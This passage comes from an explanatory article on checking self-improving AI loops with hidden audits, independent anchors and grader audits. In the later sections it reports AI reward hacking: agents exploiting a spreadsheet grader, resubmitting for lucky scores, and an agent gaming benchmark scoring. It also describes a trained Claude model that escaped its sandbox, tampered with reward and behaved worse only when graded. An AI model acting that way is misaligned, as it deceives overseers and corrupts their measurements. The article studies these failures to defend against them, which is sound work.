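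The inequality sets the same limit on any gate. It doesn't imply that an agent's own tests are always uninformative or that outside tests are always better. Extra evidence helps only if it distinguishes good candidates from bad ones.

### A sealed gate for self-written programs

Guo and colleagues added outside evidence through a gate called SEAL. The agent still writes its own tests and debugs with them, but a hidden audit decides whether to keep its changes. The audit plays the changed program, called the candidate, and the current program on a fixed set of games, separate from the games used for the final measurement. If the candidate scores clearly worse, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate.

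SEAL accepts a candidate if its audit score is at least the current program's score minus some slack. This blocks large losses but, unlike REUSE, doesn't require an improvement. Small losses can add up. If the slack is 10% of the current score, for example, ten accepted changes could reduce the audit score by as much as 65%.

The table gives average hidden scores in Breakout after ten rounds. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and a human player scores 30.5. Each average comes from three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst run. In the last column, the agent also saw the audit's scores after a rejection.

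| Model | No gate | Agent's own tests as gate | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
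| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models averaged higher with SEAL than with no gate, so SEAL very probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain, because results varied widely between runs. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest average with SEAL, 35.1, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart, so at least one of its three runs scored below 18, which is less than the model's average without a gate.

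The same caution applies to the effect of revealing audit scores. Five of the six models had lower averages when the scores were revealed, and the sixth had the same average. If revealing the scores made no difference, all five of those averages would be lower only about 3% of the time. This supports keeping the scores hidden, but most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

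Results from other games are similar. In 12 comparisons across three games and four models, SEAL's average was higher in nine, equal in two and slightly lower in one. For example, GPT-5.5's average in Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640, and its Pong score rose from −21 to −6, which is still a clear loss.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the outside audit, because any gate that can reject a change also preserves earlier progress. In a smaller Breakout comparison, Guo and colleagues gave every method the same number of proposals. Four models averaged 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with their own tests as the gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The models' own tests therefore provided about 80% of SEAL's gain over no gate here, although they did much worse relative to SEAL in the main experiment.

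A hidden audit can also rank two programs incorrectly. In one longer Breakout run with SEAL, the second accepted program scored higher on the audit than the one it replaced (14.2 versus 12.7) but lower in the final measurement (13.8 versus 17.6). SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, probably correctly, since their audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. The run never recovered the better program it had replaced.

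## Checking against several independent anchors

When a hidden audit ranks two programs incorrectly, as in that Breakout run, its own scores can't reveal the mistake, but a second check with different weaknesses might. A loop's owner can therefore check the system against several anchors from independent sources. An anchor is a reference that the loop cannot change, such as an answer key, an executable check or a set of human-labelled examples. "Multi-anchor evaluation" is a descriptive phrase for this practice, not an established technical term.

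### Independent items and independent graders

Two anchors can be independent in their test items, in their graders or in both. Testing on new items can reveal that a score came from luck or memorisation, and using a new grader can reveal systematic errors in the original one. In the booking-form example, marking the original 40 strings against confirmed bookings would expose a faulty answer key but not a lookup table of correct dates, because the table's answers would pass again.

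*Autorubric* (2026) describes a check that changed both the grader and the reviews. A loop improved an agent's instructions for writing reviews, with Gemini-3-Flash grading the reviews against a rubric, or list of marking criteria. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written reviews, the score still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, slightly below the 0.78 for expert-curated instructions. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one grader or one batch of reviews, but a flaw in the rubric could still inflate both results.

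The table lists five kinds of anchor, with an example of each for the date function.

| Anchor | Example | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | Write random dates in many formats and check that the function recovers them | Wrong outputs, however plausible | Formats that the check's writer left out |
| Answer key from another source | Bookings that customers later confirmed | Mistakes in the first key | Mistakes common to both sources |
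| Expert labels | Booking clerks decide how to read unclear strings | Results that meet formal criteria but make no sense | Rare errors, because experts can label only a few items |
| Tests written by another party | A second team writes tests from the task description | A misreading that the program shares with its own tests | Ambiguities that mislead both teams |
| Outcome in use | Fewer customers correct their booking dates | Gains that exist only on tests | Effects that other changes hide |

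Sixty-nine percent of the self-improving systems covered by *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) check their work against answer keys or tests.

Expert labels can reveal problems that a formal check misses. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training loop creates practice questions by editing real recordings, for example to change the heart rate, and a program then measures the edited signal. In a run of 10,000 edits, the average error was within the researchers' limits for all six features. Two physicians who reviewed 240 examples were less satisfied, giving scores of 0.82 out of 1 for whether the edit had achieved its target and 0.76 for whether the recording supported the written explanation.

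A result that looks strong in the laboratory can fail in practice. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude far outperformed human researchers on a problem in which a weak model must teach a stronger one. When Anthropic tried the winning method on its own production models, the effect vanished.

### How a shared bias inflates an audit

Chen and colleagues work out what happens when an audit's grader has some of the same systematic error, b, as the loop's grader. They call the shared part λ (lambda). It is 1 if the audit uses the same grader in the same way, and 0 if its grader's errors are unrelated to b. As long as the rest of the audit's error averages out to zero,

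expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected rise in b

Suppose a loop raises true ability by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises b by 0.30. Leaving noise aside, the development score rises by 0.40. An anchor with λ = 0.8 shows a gain of 0.34, which is 0.24 too high, while an anchor with λ = 0.1 shows a gain of 0.13, which is only 0.03 too high. The owner doesn't know the true gain or either λ, but can take the 0.21 gap between the anchors as a warning.

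The gap between two anchors is the difference between their λ values multiplied by the rise in b, so a second anchor that shares the bias equally (the same λ) adds no warning. With λ = 0.8 for each, for example, both give 0.34, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

A gap can also arise without exploitation. The anchors may measure somewhat different abilities, or one gain may be high by chance. With 200 separate pass/fail items per anchor and scores near 50%, the gap between two gains has a standard deviation of about 7 points if all the errors are independent. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 5 points but would rarely produce one of 21.

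Bias that builds up slowly is harder to notice. If each of 30 promotions raises b by 0.01, the anchor with λ = 0.8 overstates the gain by the same 0.24 in total, but each promotion adds only 0.008.

To estimate λ, the owner needs a reference grader whose errors are unrelated to b. Chen and colleagues suggest an executable check of the claimed property, a panel of experts with measured agreement or a fixed set of labelled examples. Then

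λ = (anchor's gain − reference's gain) / (development gain − reference's gain)

For the anchor that reports 0.34, this gives 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. But if the reference has the same bias as the anchor, it also reports 0.34, and the estimate is zero, which wrongly suggests that the anchor is fully independent.

We can make a rough estimate of λ from Zhou's experiment with grade-school mathematics, because accuracy stayed flat while the judges accepted more wrong answers. In the run with the mildest inflation, λ is about 0.8 for a larger Qwen judge, 0.6 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. It is about 0.4 for the panel of judges from three model families, no better than for the Llama judge alone.

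A grader's λ also depends on its instructions. Zhou's judge became much harder to fool when it had to write its own answer before grading.

### Combining anchors into a decision

With several anchors, the owner needs a rule for deciding whether to accept a change. Each rule will reject some good changes, and most give the loop something new to exploit.

| Rule | Cost in false rejections | New target for the loop |
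|---|---|---|
| Average the anchors | Low, because averaging reduces noise | Whichever anchor is easiest to raise |
| Every anchor must pass | High, and usually higher with each added anchor | The pass mark of each anchor |
| Use the worst score | High, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low | Whichever anchor is currently lowest |
| Raise an alarm when anchors disagree | None until a person steps in, but false alarms waste that person's time | None, if the loop gets no information about the alarms |

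Averaging the anchors' scores can hide the disagreement that makes using several anchors useful. If three anchors have λ values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the example above, their average overstates the gain by 0.10, and readers can't detect the error from the average alone.

The benefit of requiring a change to pass every anchor depends on how independent the anchors' errors are. Suppose each of three anchors wrongly rejects 10% of real improvements and wrongly accepts 20% of useless changes. If their errors are independent, the combined rule rejects about 27% of real improvements and accepts only 0.8% of useless changes. If their errors all coincide, the rates stay at 10% and 20%, the same as with one anchor.

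The worst-score rule tends to underestimate a candidate's gain, the reverse of the winner's curse. If three anchors are equally noisy, the lowest of their scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. If the noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 3 points, a candidate that truly gains 2 points on every anchor has an expected worst result of about −0.5 points.

Whatever the rule, at least one anchor should play no part in selection. If the loop keeps the candidates with the best average on three anchors, that average becomes its development score. The shared-bias equation then applies again, with b as the average error of all three.

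An anchor used only to veto candidates still influences which ones are selected. Expert labels are often a good choice for the reserved anchor, because they are too slow and expensive to use in every round anyway. The reserved anchor can be used to trigger an alarm during a run, but if the owner changes the loop in response, the final result must be checked against another reserved anchor.

### An audit kept out of every choice

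*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a large study supported by Anthropic, used several anchors in this way. AI agents looked for methods of training small open models that would reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents knew which benchmarks supplied the development score but never saw the test items.

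The study used four kinds of measurement:

- Three to five safety benchmarks supplied the development score. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed.
- Three benchmarks of general ability acted as a veto.
- The agents didn't know about a further safety benchmark, which the researchers kept hidden.
- In Petri, an auditing tool, one model invents conversations designed to provoke the fault and a model judge scores the responses.

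The development score was the geometric mean of the closed shares, a compromise between their ordinary average and the lowest share. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If any share is zero, the score is zero, so a method can't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten faults, the method with the highest development score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent check on the ones they chose. Petri still was, because they had not used it to make any choices, and the chosen methods improved on the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison. Optimising only one benchmark did not produce a gain that generalised,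 which supports using several.

The veto was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the general benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's. According to Chen and colleagues, this requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and none was vetoed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten are, even though some of the runs share a starting model. The training therefore probably did some harm that no single test could establish.

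The anchors' test items were also more independent than their graders. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents had optimised for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri conversations, and some of the development benchmarks also used model judges. A bias shared by these judges could explain part of the gain.

Agents still tried to exploit noise even though they saw only scores. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, including 26 cases where agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier result. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault. The final review used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cases.

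In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri itself supplied the development score. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri scores guided the search, the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

### When gains shrink on outside benchmarks

An outside anchor is most informative when the owner can compare it with the loop's own feedback after every round. In ECG-RSI, 3,000 feedback questions reveal the model's weaknesses, and a separate selection set determines which of three training mixtures to keep. Seven outside benchmarks are kept out of both steps.

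| Round | Errors on 3,000 feedback questions | Selection score | Average on seven outside benchmarks | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,189 | – | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 983 | 42.66 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 803 | 45.08 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 640 | 46.03 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

Feedback errors fell fairly steadily, by 206, 180 and 163, while the average gain on the outside benchmarks almost disappeared. In round 3, scores fell on four of the seven benchmarks, and the average rose only because the other three gained more. A rule that no benchmark score may fall would have rejected that round. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.4 points for the outside average in round 1, so a gain of 0.38 points could easily be noise.

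The model may have increasingly fitted the kinds of question in the feedback set. But it may also have had little room left to improve on the benchmarks, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general model in the comparison, averaged only 44.50. On another test, based on a database of annotated heart recordings, accuracy rose by 4 points in round 3, so the model may still have been learning something.

Gains on outside benchmarks don't always fade so quickly. In *The Trinity*, the first round also brought the largest improvement, but the next three rounds together added 6.4 points on unseen benchmarks.

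### Graders that change with the system

A fixed grader stops being useful once every candidate satisfies it. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a loop wrote scientific papers for a fixed model reviewer, and by the end the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers. Some loops therefore improve the grader along with the system.

This creates a risk of grader drift, a change in the marking standard over time. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish drift from the distortion caused by a biased but fixed grader. *DecoEvo* describes how drift can happen when the current system's score determines which rubric the loop keeps, since apparent progress can then come from a rubric that is easier to satisfy.

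In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) guard against drift with a small reference set and a separate audit. Their grader combines small detectors, each of which flags one kind of drawback in an output. An evolutionary search looks for combinations that agree with ten reference items, and also uses the consensus on unlabelled outputs. The researchers then audit the grader against a held-out anchor that it never reads.

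Ten items alone would be a weak safeguard. Even if a grader agreed with all ten, it could still be wrong on as many as 26% of similar items, at 95% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on programming, database queries and report writing. Skills evolved with this grader achieved 88% to 110% of the held-out improvement that the same loop produced with true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the anchor-based protections, the grader collapsed into a detector that provided no useful information.

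The report-writing skills learned to exploit their rubric, which would have looked like progress from the rubric scores alone. An independent judge exposed the problem, and one detector was enough to fix it. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to those from before the evolution in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first released in June 2026, applies a similar principle to an archive of agents that rewrite their own code:

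1. The search freezes one grader and uses it for every candidate until the next checkpoint.
2. In the meantime, it creates rival graders and tests them on a fixed reference set, such as proofs that people have already graded.
3. At the checkpoint, a rival replaces the current grader only if its cautious score is higher. This score is the lower end of the plausible range for its accuracy. A rival that is right on all five items it has seen gets 0.61, while a current grader that is right on 45 of 50 gets about 0.80 and stays.
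4. After a replacement, the search deletes all scores that depended on the old grader.

The results on proof writing show why an evolved grader should not evaluate the system it evolved with. A panel of three graders gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 on 20 Olympiad problems, compared with 4.07 for a human-engineered pipeline for such problems. One of the three graders had evolved in the same run as the prover. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-engineered pipeline 4.08. The prover's lead came entirely from that grader's scores, although with standard errors of about 0.4, neither difference is reliable.

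Counting proofs with full marks makes the disagreement clearer. All three graders gave full marks to 11 of the pipeline's 20 proofs. The evolved prover's own grader gave full marks to 12 of its proofs, while the other two gave them to eight and nine. A bias shared by the prover and its grader would produce this pattern. The evolved grader may still be right about some of the disputed proofs, since it matched human grades better than the other graders in a separate test.

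Reviewers on a panel can also agree that a system improved while disagreeing about how good it is. Four model reviewers accepted 1%, 10%, 12% and 64% of the papers from the same baseline writer. All four accepted more papers from the evolved writer, and the average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, so the gain doesn't depend on one lenient reviewer. But all four ran on GPT-5.5, and no person reviewed the generated papers.

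Passing a fixed reference test doesn't ensure that a grader works on the candidates it will judge. For programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the search used executable tests together with a code reviewer, which it replaced several times. Of the seven reviewers in the paper's appendix table, six accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. The last accepted only 21% of the failing patches, but it also rejected 65% of those that passed.

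The best coding agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks, only two more than a search without an evolving reviewer. The agent appeared before that last reviewer came into use, so the gain can't be due to the only reviewer that could reliably tell bad patches from good ones.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reference also restricts a grader to what the reference can measure. For paper reviewing, they also gave new reviewers credit, after each replacement, for rejecting AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers, but its agreement with the human decisions fell from 84% to 80%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which none of the anchors measured.

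### Separating grader drift from progress

If the grader changes during a run, the scores before and after the change aren't comparable. The owner can fix this by saving each version's outputs and regrading the old ones with the new grader.

Suppose version 10 scored 60 under the old grader, version 20 scores 75 under the new one, and the new grader gives version 10's saved outputs 72. Then 12 points of the 15-point rise come from a more lenient grader and only 3 from a difference between the versions. The owner can also have the old grader mark version 20. If it gives 66, the improvement is 6 points under the old grader instead of 3, which suggests that the two graders use different criteria. A stricter new grader would lower scores and could hide real progress.

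The Red Queen search re-scores old candidates only when it returns to them, and it reuses saved outputs where possible. Deleting the old scores matters because they can otherwise outweigh the new grader's scores. In a control run that kept them, replacing the grader barely changed the ranking of candidates.

The number of extra evaluations depends on how often the grader can change. Re-scoring everything after each of 12,288 evaluations would take about 75 million extra evaluations. The search allows the grader to be replaced only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which limits the extra work to about twice the original budget.

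Re-scoring corrects for a change in the standard, but not for errors that the old and new graders share. It can also mislead if the new grader has come to favour the current system's style, as the prover's own grader may have done. A fixed reference helps compare the graders, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that it doesn't make the outputs being graded comparable. To compare those, the owner needs to test the old and new versions of the system directly against an anchor that influenced neither the system nor its grader.

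Even human labels can become outdated. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that as more systems use model judges internally, their outputs drift towards what those judges recognise. A judge's agreement with people on older outputs then no longer shows how well it grades new ones. Dietz therefore recommends involving people in every evaluation cycle. For a self-training loop, that means having people label some of the current version's outputs, as well as outputs collected before the run began.

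## Where held-out and independently supplied tests fail

Labelling recent outputs keeps an anchor up to date, but the owner still has to trust the person or system that labels them. Tests from an outside supplier may only replace the owner's mistakes with the supplier's.

### Fresh items, same flawed grader

*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a loop that improves an agent without changing its model. A solver attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty workbook. A second agent, the evolver, reads those attempts and rewrites the solver's skills, which are short instruction files that the solver opens when a task needs them. The evolver's machine receives only training tasks, the solver's attempts at them and the resulting scores. The split into training, validation and test tasks is fixed before the evolver writes anything, so the evolver can't drop the tasks that the solver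 fails.

This kind of isolation can't protect against a faulty grader, as an earlier version of the system showed. A spreadsheet file stores each formula with its last calculated result. The grader for SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, compared those stored results with the correct workbook but never recalculated the formulas. The evolver found this gap and wrote a skill to exploit it.

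Because the grader had the same gap for every workbook, the skill could earn undeserved marks on hidden tasks just as it did on visible ones. In the shared-bias equation, an audit with this grader has λ = 1, however new its items are. A second grader that recalculates the formulas could expose the problem even on old saved outputs.

The current grader recalculates every formula. Huang and colleagues also removed tasks they could not use as supplied, some because the reference workbook's stored values disagreed with a fresh calculation. That left 218 of 297 tasks. Under the repaired grader, the solver passed 81 of 312 held-out attempts without skills and 126 with them, a gain of about 14 percentage points. The new version of the loop therefore found real improvements. Huang and colleagues advise checking the grader before a run, and they have the user, rather than an agent, supply it.

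A grader can also give a loop wrong scores because it simplifies the world. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes the robot that learned to stop on the surface of a sphere. Over 123 rounds, coding agents rewrote the skills of a simulated kitchen robot whose main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it lay inside a sphere of radius 0.85 metres around the base of the robot's arm. In 276 recorded successes, the target was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres from the base, and the arm then failed to reach the object. New kitchen scenes would not have exposed this, because the evaluator would have used the same sphere in each.

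The parking distances clustered at the pass mark, which was a warning. If they had been spread evenly over 20 centimetres, only about one in 200 would have fallen within any given millimetre. An owner can check for this kind of clustering without a second grader.

Wang eventually replaced the sphere with a check based on the robot's actual controller. The loop could not have done this itself, since only people were allowed to change its evaluators and tests. Over the whole run, people made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and other supporting software, about twice the 57 skill changes that the loop accepted.

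### Supplied tests that are wrong or open to abuse

Tests from outside the project can have serious faults even after careful review. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from SWE-bench and kept 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified. Each problem's hidden tests come from the fix that the program's developers made.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Because the audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, this percentage is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. But even if no other problems were flawed, these 82 would make up 16.4% of the full 500.

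Most of the flaws could make a correct solution fail. In 49 problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, they checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had various faults.

Tests that reject correct fixes for differing from the developers' own can reward memorisation, because a model that remembers the developers' fix has an advantage over one that works out the problem itself. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew roughly when the developers had introduced the parameter. A loop that selects on these tests would favour changes that help a model recall or guess the developers' choices.

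Hidden tests can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that 26 of the 500 problems had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

Some graders are so poorly protected that a system can score well without attempting the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that UC Berkeley researchers built to attack the scoring of eight benchmarks. The agent scored about 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. The researchers blame poor isolation between the system under test and the software that scores it. Zhang and colleagues explain that, for three of the benchmarks, the official tests ran in an environment that the tested system could alter.

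The Berkeley results show what an agent meant to break benchmarks can do, not how often ordinary agents exploit them. But Buntz also cites earlier tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which older models exploited visible scoring programs, and did so in every run on certain tasks. New held-out tasks don't protect against an exploit that works regardless of the task.

The best defence is to test the grader before the loop starts. Zhang and colleagues check official graders against a set of prepared solutions, some correct and some deliberately damaged. They use up to five checks, depending on the benchmark:

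1. The grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the prepared solutions and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one of the grader's checks, at least one prepared solution reveals the loss.
4. A person reviews every verdict that contradicts the expected one.
5. Three repeated runs produce the same verdicts.

An empty solution is easy to add to the set and useful, since any grader that accepts it is broken. But neither empty nor damaged solutions test whether a system can interfere with the scoring. To guard against interference, the owner should run the grader where the tested system can't access it and have another agent try to score points without doing the task.

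### Suppliers that share sources

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which other researchers had built. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit. An automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

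Two of the four main faults were ones OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for requirements missing from the description. Both benchmarks have these faults because their material comes from the public or private history of software projects. Developers write problem reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one specific change, with no intention of using either as an exam.

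Although the two benchmarks came from different suppliers, an owner who used both as anchors would therefore have had much less than two independent checks. The audits don't show how much less, because they count faulty tasks and don't measure how often a system scores higher on both benchmarks for the same wrong reason.

Broken tasks did affect the reported scores. The best model had passed 587 public tasks (80.3%), but the engineers considered only 482 of the public tasks sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes were probably deserved, since a correct solution can happen to match an overly strict test. Others may have come from tests that accept incomplete work, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks.

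Public sources also let the same items leak to every developer. In the first audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 could see the answers, so in the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced parts of the original fixes or specific wording from the problem descriptions, so switching to another company's model would not have avoided this contamination.

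OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix. A benchmark can thus improve on one kind of error while repeating another, so its owners need to check for both.

OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. These tasks cost more, but they don't start out on the public internet, and the developers can make each description match its tests. Whoever supplies the tasks, it helps to know where each one came from. Two sets that draw on the same projects, or that the same model wrote, should count as one source until someone has checked how their errors differ.

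### Graders written by machines

Most everyday work tasks come without a grader, so builders of self-training loops may want a model to write one. *Veritas* tests how well this works. A coding agent reads the task and writes a program to grade attempts at it, without seeing a reference solution or any of the attempts.

Veritas gives the coding agent a list of the evidence the finished grader will have, a library of rules that task descriptions often leave out, and a short set of principles for writing graders. It also tells the coding agent to trust the final state of a system over a transcript where the two overlap, because the agent being graded can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so.

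Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all running on the same model. The table shows agreement with the official graders, measured by Cohen's κ, with missing verdicts counted as errors.

| Benchmark | Range for the seven ordinary agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
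| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best ordinary agent was only 0.03 to 0.08, and Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once. They had also used the first two benchmarks while designing Veritas. The last two are a fairer test, and even the best machine-written graders were far from reliable on them.

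Many of the ordinary agents' low scores on Terminal-Bench came from failing to deliver a working grader. Veritas usually delivered one, but its graders were too strict and accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official graders more often made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong work.

An overly strict grader can hide real progress. Suppose a loop raises the share of tasks it truly solves from 50% to 60%, and the grader accepts a random 45% of correct solutions and no wrong ones. The score then rises from 22.5% to 27%, so the 10-point gain shows up as only 4.5 points. Detecting it equally reliably would take nearly four times as many tasks, if the before and after scores come from separate test samples. If the rejections are not random, the loop may also train the model to produce whatever style of solution the grader accepts.

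The opposite errors of machine-written and official graders could still be useful, because a person can review the cases where the two disagree. This is safer than requiring every solution to pass both graders, because that rule would still reject more than half of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

Machine-written graders can also share mistakes with one another. On one Terminal-Bench task, coding agents from two vendors, running on different models, each guessed the exact answer and wrote a grader that rejected the reference solution. Using two vendors and two models therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, though we can't estimate from one task how common shared errors are.

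Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested these graders inside a self-improvement loop. Most of the solutions in their study were artificial, such as empty attempts or reference solutions with a damaged file, and real attempts may be harder to grade.

### When a system can recognise a test

Even a well-built test can mislead if the system behaves differently when it expects to be graded. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit, to see what might happen in a training run without serious efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

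The model learned to cheat on its training tasks, and this cheating generalised to more serious misconduct. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack in these tests. The trained model would also tamper with its own reward and give dangerous advice if that would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

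When there was no clear grader, or nothing to gain from misbehaving, the model appeared to behave as its developers intended. One of the researchers says it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything is wrong. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model normally refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to misbehave in such cases by announcing that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

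A self-training loop rewards a system only for what it does on graded tasks, so selection puts little direct pressure on its behaviour elsewhere. A held-out set that also looks like an exam measures how the system behaves in exams. The result could be too high, because the system adapts its behaviour to satisfy a grader, or it could suggest more cheating than users would encounter. An audit made up of ordinary conversations, on the other hand, can miss misconduct that appears once the system is being scored.

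Some everyday tasks also have visible graders. A programmer may ask an agent to make a set of tests pass, or a manager may give it a sales target. These jobs may resemble the model's training tasks more than they resemble a conversation.

Qi and colleagues deliberately chose bad training environments, so their model's behaviour can't be used to estimate how ordinary models behave. But milder signs of the same tendency appear in normal training. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

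*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tracks this tendency by comparing how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader prefers and with its beliefs about what its developers prefer. Two models trained to exploit graders, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, responded more strongly to the grader's preferences, relative to the developers', than the original models did. The documents used to change their beliefs never mentioned the exploits they had learned, which suggests that the models had learned to please graders in general. A sudden rise in this measure during training may therefore be a sign that the grader is rewarding something the developers don't want.

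It is still unclear why the misconduct stayed so closely tied to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten discusses a theory that quick habits, such as writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while long plans to win a reward appear only when there is a reward to win. If the theory is right, an exam would be a fair guide to a system's habits but not to whether it will scheme in everyday work. The theory rests mainly on one user's experience with two models, so it needs proper testing.

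In the meantime, an owner can give the system the same tasks with and without signs of grading, such as a notice about scores or a visible test file. If its behaviour changes, neither result is enough on its own. The owner can also take some audit items from real work and grade them afterwards, as with the bookings that customers later confirmed. The system then has no test to recognise, unless the work itself comes with a visible score.

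### Tests that are too small or miss what matters

A correct and well-hidden test can still measure the wrong thing. In round 118 of Wang's robotics run, the loop accepted a change to the robot's grasp that had won comparisons in fresh scenes, including one from a task the agents never saw. Repeat tests confirmed the wins. The robot did not succeed once in the next 60 attempts at the three kitchen tasks. Over the whole run, it failed all 486 completed attempts at the fridge task.

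The grasp may well have improved, but the robot seldom got far enough to benefit. The fridge task has about 15 steps. In the later rounds, 57% of attempts failed at the first step, and only 0.9% passed the first five. Wang expresses the problem as

rise in task success = chance of reaching the step × rise in success at that step × chance of completing the later steps

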